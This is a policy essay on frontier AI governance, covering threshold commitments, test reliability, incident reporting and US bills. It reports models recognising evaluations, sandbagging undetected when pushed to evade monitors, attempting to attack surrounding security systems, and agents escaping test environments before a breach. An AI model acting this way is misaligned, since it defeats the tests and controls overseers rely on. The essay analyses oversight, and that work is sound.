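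All this matters more when competitors keep developing AI. Anthropic argued that if it stopped, less careful developers could take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any preset response can create this incentive if the people it would burden are also the ones who interpret the test.

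In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. It kept its existing safeguards and moved some of the stricter ones, such as security against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. In an April revision, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

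The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was giving up firm barriers to release and relying on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to prefer honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. The old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor failed to match them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

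The escape clause made the old pledge weaker than it looked, but the pledge still gave outsiders something definite to hold the company to, and breaking it would have been embarrassing. It is much harder to embarrass a company for missing a goal it has called non-binding. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic considers the problem collective, it should campaign harder for regulation.

Anthropic's conduct since then has been more cautious than the new policy required. Version 3.0 removed all mention of cyber operations, which had never been a formal category, yet six weeks later the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had slowed the development of new models by six weeks. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company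 will review the delay in January and extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. Amodei said the decision to slow down had nothing to do with any incident. Both decisions favour judgment over fixed rules, at least when the people judging are careful, but Anthropic can reverse either one whenever it likes.

Anthropic also declared that it had reached one of its remaining thresholds, for AI research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A document published a day earlier with its newest model, Mythos 5.2, said that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent, and declaring early leaves more time to prepare.

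Declaring the threshold early may also have been easier because it requires little of the company. Under version 3.0, once a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic is committed to pursuing the relevant goals on its own list. Companies will declare a threshold more readily when the consequences are mild, but the declaration then offers less protection.

### Triggers that a government could set

A government can use the same method for responses that no company controls. Rosen and Covino propose that the Director of National Intelligence, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, choose measurable signs that AI is approaching a level of national security concern. The National Security Council would help tie each sign to a defined response, such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated cyber defence. By contrast, the June 2026 executive order created cyber tests but let developers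 decide whether to take part.

Government indicators could also cover foreign models, which American companies cannot hold back. Rosen and Covino estimated in spring 2026 that China's AI was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If testers found that an unreleased American model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, then by that estimate the government would have perhaps eight months before a similar model existed outside its control. A preset response could release money for vaccines on the day of the finding, which might avoid months of debate in Congress.

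A binding rule would also remove part of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because every American developer would face the same requirement. CSET has warned that competition may push companies to release models that exceed their own risk thresholds. It suggests that CAISI publish guidance on which risks are intolerable. Guidance would help a cautious company justify a delay to its investors, but competitors could ignore it, and foreign developers could ignore even a binding American rule.

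Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. This is useful because it makes them plan for the next danger before they have a finished product to defend. Anthropic's early policy deliberately left its higher levels largely undefined, and the company now regards detailed requirements for distant levels as too rigid. A reasonable compromise would be to require detail only for the next level and set a fixed date for writing the one after.

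In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include testing, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit could work as a preset response if the law specified how to measure the pace of improvement. Measuring it would be difficult, since Anthropic itself relied on expectations about future models to decide that it had reached its research threshold.

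Governments would also have Anthropic's incentive problem. An official who declares a threshold crossed may have to restrict an important company or ask Congress for money, and may prefer to order another study. Legislators could reduce the temptation by giving the measurement to people who wouldn't face the consequences of the response. They could also make the response automatic unless a named senior official stops it and publishes the reasons. Congress would have to provide the legal authority and the money beforehand, because otherwise officials would still have to argue for them after the threshold was crossed.

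### What current tests miss

Responses fixed in advance depend on tests, which have become less reliable as models have improved, partly because models recognize when they are being tested. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, found signs of this recognition in 41.1% of samples when Astra was reasoning at length. In the document published with the model, OpenAI lists this awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can show.

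After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. The scores alone don't show whether Astra is much better behaved or recognized some of the trials as traps.

A model could also do badly on tests on purpose to hide a skill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected. The testers had asked for this behaviour, so it is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities on its own initiative, but the same monitoring might miss a later model that did.

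Other tests have become too easy. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests. Staff who work with a model every day may well be good judges of it, but 16 is a small sample, and their employer had an interest in the answer. Anthropic said that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

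Once every new model can do the tasks in a test for dangerous capabilities, the test can no longer clear any of them. If a government treats each model as dangerous until a test clears it, every later model will stay restricted, even if it is harmless, until someone writes a harder test. The government therefore has to pay for new tests well before the old ones stop working.

Outside testers also see too few models. Rosen and Covino note that agreements between developers and CAISI appear to cover only models that companies intend to release, though the most capable ones may be internal. The prototype that played a key role in the Hugging Face breach was an internal model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated it without naming it publicly.

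Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models. Amodei goes further and wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Unlike occasional visitors, these evaluators could notice a dangerous model that nobody had scheduled for a test. Anthropic's own risk reports are a weaker check, because they cover an internal model only if the company decides the model could pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

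### How test errors should affect the response

Even a good test misses some dangerous models and flags some harmless ones, and how many of each depends on how many models are dangerous to begin with. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test is right 90% of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. It catches nine of the dangerous models and misses one. It also wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless models. If the government holds back every flagged model, it holds back 18, and half of them are harmless.

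This is a strong reason not to attach a severe and permanent response to a single test. Passing the test also does not guarantee safety, because one of the 82 models that pass is dangerous. Developers still need to monitor models after release and be able to withdraw them.

A second test can reduce either kind of mistake, but the usual ways of combining two tests make the other kind more common. The table assumes that the second test is also right 90% of the time and that its errors are independent of the first test's. The fractions are averages.

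| Rule | Dangerous models held | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models held | Share of holds that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold if a single test flags the model | 9 | 1 | 9 | 50% |
| Hold only if both tests flag it | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Hold if either test flags it | 9.9 | 0.1 | 17.1 | 63% |

It is hard to ensure that two tests make independent errors. A model that hides its ability in one set of questions will probably do the same in another, and a second test that repeats every error of the first adds nothing. The second test should therefore be of a different kind. With Astra, OpenAI followed automated benchmarks with expert-led attacks on real software.

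The best response also depends on how common dangerous models are. If one model in 100 is dangerous, the same single test catches an average of 0.9 dangerous models and wrongly flags 9.9 safe ones for every 100 tested, so about 92% of holds are mistaken. If half the models are dangerous, 10% of holds are mistaken. A response that is too harsh while a capability is rare may therefore become reasonable as the capability spreads, even if the test never improves, so officials should review the response as well as the threshold.

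Adding costs to the example shows how severe the response at each stage can be. Suppose a two-week hold costs a developer $50 million and a permanent ban on release costs $5 billion. If the government bans all 18 models that fail the first test, the nine mistaken bans cost $45 billion. If it instead holds all 18 for two weeks while testers run the second test, the holds cost $0.9 billion. It then bans only the models that fail both tests, so mistaken bans cost $4.5 billion on average, for a total of $5.4 billion.

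The two-stage approach saves $39.6 billion but lets through an average of 0.9 more dangerous models. It is the better choice if the expected harm from releasing one is below $44 billion. That may be true of most models with strong hacking skills, especially if the developer can withdraw them later, but may not be true of a model that could help start a pandemic.

The first warning should lead to a quick, reversible measure, such as delaying release, tightening isolation or giving fewer people access, with a deadline for the second test. Lasting restrictions can wait for confirmation. OpenAI followed roughly this order with Astra. It isolated the model and paused some work when it could not rule out the Critical level, spent 25 days gathering evidence, and then settled the terms of release. The suspension of Fable 5 was also brief, but it cut off every user at once and had no published review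 date.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards that act on individual users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's monitoring may mistake legitimate work for an attack. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review a flagged action before the model continues. When another company's software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. A review disrupts an honest user's work much less than losing the task does, so OpenAI can accept more false alarms where a person is available to check.

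Publishing a model's weights calls for the strictest of the three rules in the table, which is to hold the release if either test flags the model. Most of those holds would be mistaken, but they would delay a harmless model by only a few weeks, and nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published.

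## Reporting and investigating incidents

Tests miss some dangerous models and can't show whether staff will set up future tests properly. Incidents and near misses provide some of the missing evidence. Under a comprehensive framework, officials use each event to check whether the list of risks is incomplete or a safeguard failed. This works only if someone reports it, an independent investigator finds out why it happened, and the rules can change as a result.

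### Defining a reportable event

A rule that requires reports only after serious harm will produce few reports, and they will come too late. California and New York require developers to report four kinds of incident, but only one, a model deceiving its developer, must be reported even when it causes no actual harm.

Older industries have a much lower threshold for reporting. Ortega describes a nuclear plant in Connecticut that had to notify regulators in 2024 because a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. Airlines must report any fire in flight. Staff can recognize these events without judging how serious they might have become.

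AI incidents are rarely as easy to recognize as a fire. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines a serious AI hazard partly as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. Ortega objects that on-call engineers may know nothing about water treatment, for example, and so couldn't tell whether an attack on a treatment plant meets that definition.

Ortega's own proposal has three phases:

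- **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. It might claim that the model cannot help a non-expert attack the power grid and cite an uplift study as evidence. Any event that weakens a claim in the document counts as an incident.
- **Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates any emergency containment.
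- **Hardening defences.** The agency investigates the cause and can order all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

This definition automatically includes near misses, because an event can disprove a claim without hurting anyone. But it gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. However, deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim takes much the same judgment that the definition was meant to avoid. Narrow claims can instead lead to too many reports. For example, a developer that claims its safeguards resist jailbreaks may have to file reports every week.

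A short list of fixed triggers would help with both problems. It could include an agent reaching a network outside its test environment, an unauthorized copy of the weights, and any tampering with activity logs.

Ortega's regime covers only publicly released models, though Ortega notes that developers could write the same document for internal ones. That extension would be valuable because, if OpenAI had been required to claim in writing that agents under test could not leave their test environments, the earlier escapes would have been reportable weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

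### Deadlines

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Usual deadline | Faster deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
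| New York RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 15 days for most serious harms | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Ortega's proposal | The developer discovers the incident | 24 hours | None |

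The EU Code counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured, so it includes thefts that the state laws would not cover.

New York's deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025). Three days seems enough for a first report, since both states require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Developers can amend the report later, which helps answer the usual argument for more time, that early accounts of an incident are often wrong. The EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York's "reasonable belief" standard prevents a company from delaying the report by prolonging its investigation.

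A reporting deadline only helps if the developer notices the incident. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. The true share is probably higher, because incidents that a company catches and fixes quietly seldom reach such a database. Reporting deadlines still need to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise a careless developer, who notices incidents later, gets more time than a careful one.

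### Protecting those who report

A developer may reasonably worry that an incident report will reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat the incident. Both state laws exempt the reports from public records requests. California also tells officials to strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another part of government. These protections address most of the concern, provided that the state can keep its own computers secure.

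Liability is a harder problem, because an honest report may amount to a written admission that the company lost control of its model. Anthropic has already warned investors about lawsuits over what its agents do. In California, the attorney general can receive and pass on incident reports, and is also the only one who can sue for penalties under SB 53. New York's AI office must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to write as little as possible, or to conclude that the event did not qualify as a reportable incident. California's maximum fine for failing to report may be much less than the cost of a lawsuit.

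American law already restricts the use of incident reports in lawsuits. Under the 2022 law on cyber incidents, a company's report cannot be used as evidence in court, but plaintiffs can still obtain logs and emails that were not created for the report. Similarly, plaintiffs seeking damages over an air accident cannot use the NTSB's report, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. Lawmakers could copy either rule for AI while preserving victims' right to sue. Complete immunity would go too far, because a reckless company could then escape responsibility by reporting the incident promptly.

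Employees who report incidents also need protection, especially when their employer would prefer not to report. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that their disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

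"Covered employees" are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees an agent misusing its permissions may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Choosing which reports to investigate

California and New York also accept reports from the public. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. If officials receive more reports than they can read, that choice could affect what people report later.

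Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, explored this with a simulation. An imaginary supervisor receives an average of 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organized public testing and five from experts. Each report has a cost in staff effort, a potential damage d, and a score a between 0 and 1 for how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. Its priority is

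p = log(1 + a × d)

The logarithm keeps a few extreme reports from dominating. Ten times the damage adds only about 2.3 points.

Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each of four ways of ordering the reports: by arrival, at random, by priority, and by priority with a bonus for covering different types of risk. Each run lasted 15 months. They set the supervisor's capacity at half the effort needed to handle every report that arrived in the first three months. The table gives averages for the reports the supervisor handled, and its last column is damage divided by cost.

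| Order | Potential damage | Cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| By priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| By priority, with a bonus for variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Handling reports in order of priority addresses about three times as much potential damage as handling them in order of arrival. The higher-priority reports take more work, so the damage addressed per unit of effort is about 2.4 times as high. The bonus for variety lowers this figure by only about 5%, a small loss in exchange for covering more types of risk.

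These results depend partly on the simulation's assumptions. The priority score includes damage, so choosing reports by score naturally selects damaging ones. The simulation also sets the damage scale for expert reports at five times that for users' reports.

Cebrian and colleagues then let the supervisor's choices affect later reporting. Each group of reporters has an incentive level I, which changes every month:

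next month's I = I + γ × (π − β) × I

Here π is the share of the group's reports that the supervisor handles, β is the share the group expects it to handle, and γ sets how fast people react. The incentive always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose β is 50% and γ is 0.1. If the supervisor handles 80% of experts' reports and 20% of users' reports, the experts' incentive rises 3% a month and the users' falls 3%. After a year, the experts' incentive is up about 43% and the users' is down about 31%.

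In the simulation, expert reporting became more attractive while the other two groups lost interest. Security problems became rarer, but problems that mostly users report, such as poor content moderation, returned.

Cebrian and colleagues assume in their model that people stop reporting when their reports are ignored. They also tested their method on 152,296 ChatGPT conversations flagged as toxic, but that test compared ways of ordering reports and could not show whether anyone had stopped sending them. The effect is still plausible, and it would make incident-driven policy harder for a government to avoid. After a famous cyber attack, officials might concentrate on cyber reports, receive more of them, and conclude that cyber risk was growing fastest. Meanwhile, a laboratory supplier whose report about a suspicious order got no answer might not send another.

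An agency could check whether answering reports affects later reporting by recording, for each source and type of risk, how many reports it answered and how many arrived the following year. It could also acknowledge every report and reserve perhaps a tenth of its investigators' time for a random sample, to get an unbiased picture of what the unread reports contain.

### Investigating the cause and changing the rules

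Ortega illustrates the regime with a fictional attack. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write convincing fake emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed in its national security case that the model's safeguards could not be bypassed, so the event is an incident. It calls the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid operator and gives the attacker's details to the police.

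Twenty days later, with the danger over, the agency starts looking for the cause. It obtains the attacker's full exchange with the model and runs variations of the attacker's requests until it finds which parts defeated the safeguards. It then builds a new test from similar requests and requires every developer to run it before releasing a model. Developers that had not considered this type of attack must add it to their national security cases.

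The investigators in this story can demand records and access to the model. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services neither power, and only requires it to review the reports it receives. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI gave them access. By contrast, federal inspectors can make unannounced visits to laboratories that handle certain dangerous organisms.

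A developer that routinely deletes logs or replaces a model may unintentionally destroy evidence that investigators need. A reporting law should therefore require developers to preserve the logs and the model as soon as they suspect an incident.

Other developers may have the flaw that caused an incident, so they need a technical warning within days, with the company's name removed if necessary. The public can wait longer for a full account of the cause. The state laws provide for neither. California will publish a yearly summary of anonymized and aggregated information from January 2027, and New York will follow a year later. If only three incidents qualify in a year, engineers will learn almost nothing from a summary that hides the details. Both laws let officials share individual reports with other government bodies but don't mention sharing them with other developers.

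In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA writes the rules. Even with that separation, a new rule may have little to do with the accident's cause. As an example of a regulator responding to an accident, Ortega cites the requirement that co-pilots have 1,500 hours of flying experience, introduced after a 2009 crash near Buffalo. Both pilots on that flight already had more than 1,500 hours. Before changing an AI rule, officials could ask whether the change would have prevented the incident that prompted it, and how many recorded near misses it would also have prevented.

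### What incident counts can and cannot show

Until official reports accumulate, most statistics on AI incidents come from databases built on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help compile, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD's monitor listed about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and 844 in one month of early 2024, equal to about 70% of the AI Incident Database's entire total. This gap suggests that the totals depend heavily on what each database counts.

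Both databases leave out events that no journalist heard about. In AI security, those events include most near misses inside companies and any theft of model weights that the victim has not discovered.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose treating such counts as doctors treat incomplete data on a disease. Analysts adjust the counts for delays in reporting, for how widely people use the technology, and for media attention. A panel of experts then decides which of six phases a type of incident has reached:

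1. No evidenced occurrence.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion, with no effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: a persistently high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: still common, but less frequent or severe.
6. Rare and mitigated.

Each phase has matching responses, from early monitoring for a rare problem to mandatory reporting and audits for a common one.

California requires companies to report every self-driving car collision within ten days, so its records can be used to test the AI Incident Database's raw data. The database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules for identifying phases to both series, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

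Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert judgment has to supplement the statistics. As evidence, they show that someone reading the news reports could identify when the company Cruise began and ended its service in California, and that these dates matched important shifts in the state's data. This is weak support, because they had already analysed that data. Their second case, deepfakes, shows how much the classification depends on the expert panel. The six-phase rules classified deepfakes since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues called them unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem overall.

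The scheme is least useful for the worst risks. An engineered pandemic would stay in the phase of no evidenced occurrence until it happened.

Reports of unauthorized actions by agents are more useful if developers also report how much they use the agents. Suppose incidents double from 20 to 40 a year while agents' working time rises from 10 million hours to 40 million. The rate has fallen from two incidents per million hours to one, but someone who sees only the count would think that agents had become more dangerous. Total harm may still have grown, so officials need both the count and the rate.

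Underreporting is harder to measure. Mumtaz and colleagues identified incidents to which they considered the EU's duty to report serious incidents relevant, and found no public sign of a formal report for 82.9% of them. This does not show that companies broke the law, because the researchers used software to search news reports for keywords, official reports are often confidential, and many of the incidents happened before the duty took effect.

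Public-health researchers estimate missing cases by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, and victims and journalists independently identify 30, 12 of which developers also reported. If developers reported the same share of all incidents, 40%, the true total is about 100. Publicity can make this estimate too low, because a famous incident is likely to be on both lists, which inflates the overlap.

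OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents involving their agents during 2026. A simpler check will be to see how many of these appear in California's first yearly summary. If almost none do, the legal definition is probably too narrow or developers are not reporting what they should. Officials could find out which by asking each company to explain in writing why it did or didn't report the incidents it had made public.

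## Powers over developers: the bills before Congress compared

Officials who learn from a test or an incident report that a model is dangerous need the power to act. In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law written for that purpose. The Commerce Department had used an export law to suspend Fable 5, and the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

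*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace these improvised powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the oldest of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of a 269-page draft released seven weeks earlier. Trahan summarized a revised version on 19 November, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

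On the same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan that became the SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft. Celeste Maloy is a Republican, so SAFE is the only one of the three bills whose current version has sponsors from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff announced the third bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

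The table adds a narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, for contrast.

| Bill | Stage by 4 December | Who tests | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Revised, without its Republican co-author | Private verifiers | Commerce can block dangerous models |
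| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce can block release; emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Announced | Private verifiers | No release without approval |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced | The NSA | Release waits for a review of up to 60 days |

### Whom to cover

A law can apply to companies, to models or to uses. Rules on uses bind whoever applies AI to a task, such as a hospital that diagnoses patients with it. They suit harms that depend on the task, but do not cover the theft or escape of a model before it has any customers.

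In "Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies rather than individual models. They wrote that the computing power used to train a model is a poor and quickly outdated guide to its danger, and that many risks depend on company-wide matters such as security and the internal use of models. They suggested covering companies whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a threshold, for example $1 billion, which would exempt small businesses. The weakness of this approach is that a cheap model can also be dangerous, particularly if its developer distilled it from somebody else's.

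The FRONTIER Act combines the two. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers, with spending and revenue counted over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
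| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The maximum fine for most violations is $1 million a day. A year-long violation could cost a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue $365 million, or about 1.8% of that revenue, much more than the state laws can impose for one violation. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

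A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A new developer that spent $12 billion in three years but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and need neither a safety framework nor a verifier. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by covering any developer of very large models that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

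Another problem is that the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could lower it as training becomes more efficient. The framework applies only to a developer's "frontier models", so even OpenAI could exclude a model below the threshold.

In other respects the July text is better than the state laws it resembles. It counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk even when people direct the attack, and it requires a report of any unauthorized access to model weights, even if no one is hurt. It also makes loss of control a reportable incident in its own right, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

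Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would go furthest towards regulating companies. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company". This matters because a company that wrongly assumes it isn't covered could lose the right to operate.

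### How detailed the rules should be

"From Principles to Rules" (Schuett et al., 2024) compares two ways to regulate AI developers. A principle sets a goal, such as keeping a model secure, and lets the developer decide how to meet it. A rule prescribes the method, such as a particular test before release. Compliance with rules is easier to check, but rules go out of date and can encourage companies to follow their wording rather than their purpose. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators closely watch how developers apply them, and writing more rules as good practice becomes clearer. It also recommends that governments urgently build up their regulators, because principles do little without competent oversight.

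The FRONTIER Act states its most important standard as a principle. A verifier must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. This could permit very large risks. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes, although few people would knowingly accept a 1% chance of a disaster that size. Congress could add a limit on the probability of catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for core damage. Nobody can yet estimate such a figure for an AI model with similar confidence, but a limit would at least require the verifier to state the probability it was assuming.

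SAFE would have the government set safety standards that models must meet. Officials could make these standards as specific as they liked and change them without a new statute. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, although its July text gives the regulator 180 days to set minimum requirements for what a developer's framework must address. FRONTIER therefore leaves more to the judgment of developers and verifiers than Schuett and his co-authors wanted at the start, when close oversight by regulators matters most.

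Some duties don't need this flexibility. A law can specify from the start exactly how many hours developers have to report a theft, because that deadline does not depend on how models work.

### Who tests

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organizations, the kind of private assessor that California's SB 813 provides for. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports FRONTIER, argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology but that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" could.

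The market would have only about five customers, the frontier developers, so a verifier that offended one of them would lose about a fifth of its possible clients. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and many ratings turned out far too high.

The July text has several defences against this. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry. They send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer cannot have the findings softened before officials see them. The regulator must revoke the licence of any verifier whose verified models turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer did not make. The Government Accountability Office would report every year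 on whether verifiers have stayed independent.

But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A practical reason for this immunity is that hardly any firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. With it, though, Freedman's accountability for outcomes would come almost entirely from the threat of losing a licence, and a regulator may hesitate to close a verifier if there are only two or three.

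The July text also does not fine a developer simply for rejecting a verifier's recommendations. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, the verifier says whether that is adequate, and the regulator learns the result. Regulations could require corrections in some circumstances. Otherwise, a developer could honestly report that it disagreed and carry on, unless the danger were imminent enough to justify an emergency order.

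SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. The evaluators would not depend on developers for income. Evaluators working at OpenAI every day might have noticed before the Hugging Face breach that its agents were escaping from tests. They could still become too friendly with the developers or hope to be hired by them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help.

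OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also assumes private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this industry does not exist yet, and that with so few developers the government might do the work faster and more independently. It also warns that the blueprint's testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new frontier model. Assessors would start with the same unreliable tests that developers have now, so a law can require assessments before anyone knows how to do them well.

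Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts private testers for another reason, saying they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would therefore give the testing to the NSA.

### Who may block a model

MONITOR would introduce licensing, so a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under FRONTIER, a developer could go ahead unless the government issued a halting order, which would stop the training, use or release of a model.

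The difference matters most when officials are short of time. Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year and the government can assess ten. Licensing would delay the other ten, including any harmless ones, while a system of halting orders would let developers release them without a government assessment, even if some are dangerous.

Gottheimer's bill sets a deadline to avoid both results. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but an administration that disliked the law could defeat it by leaving the reviewers' jobs unfilled. The review would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so a model with a strong tendency to escape its developer's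 control might pass.

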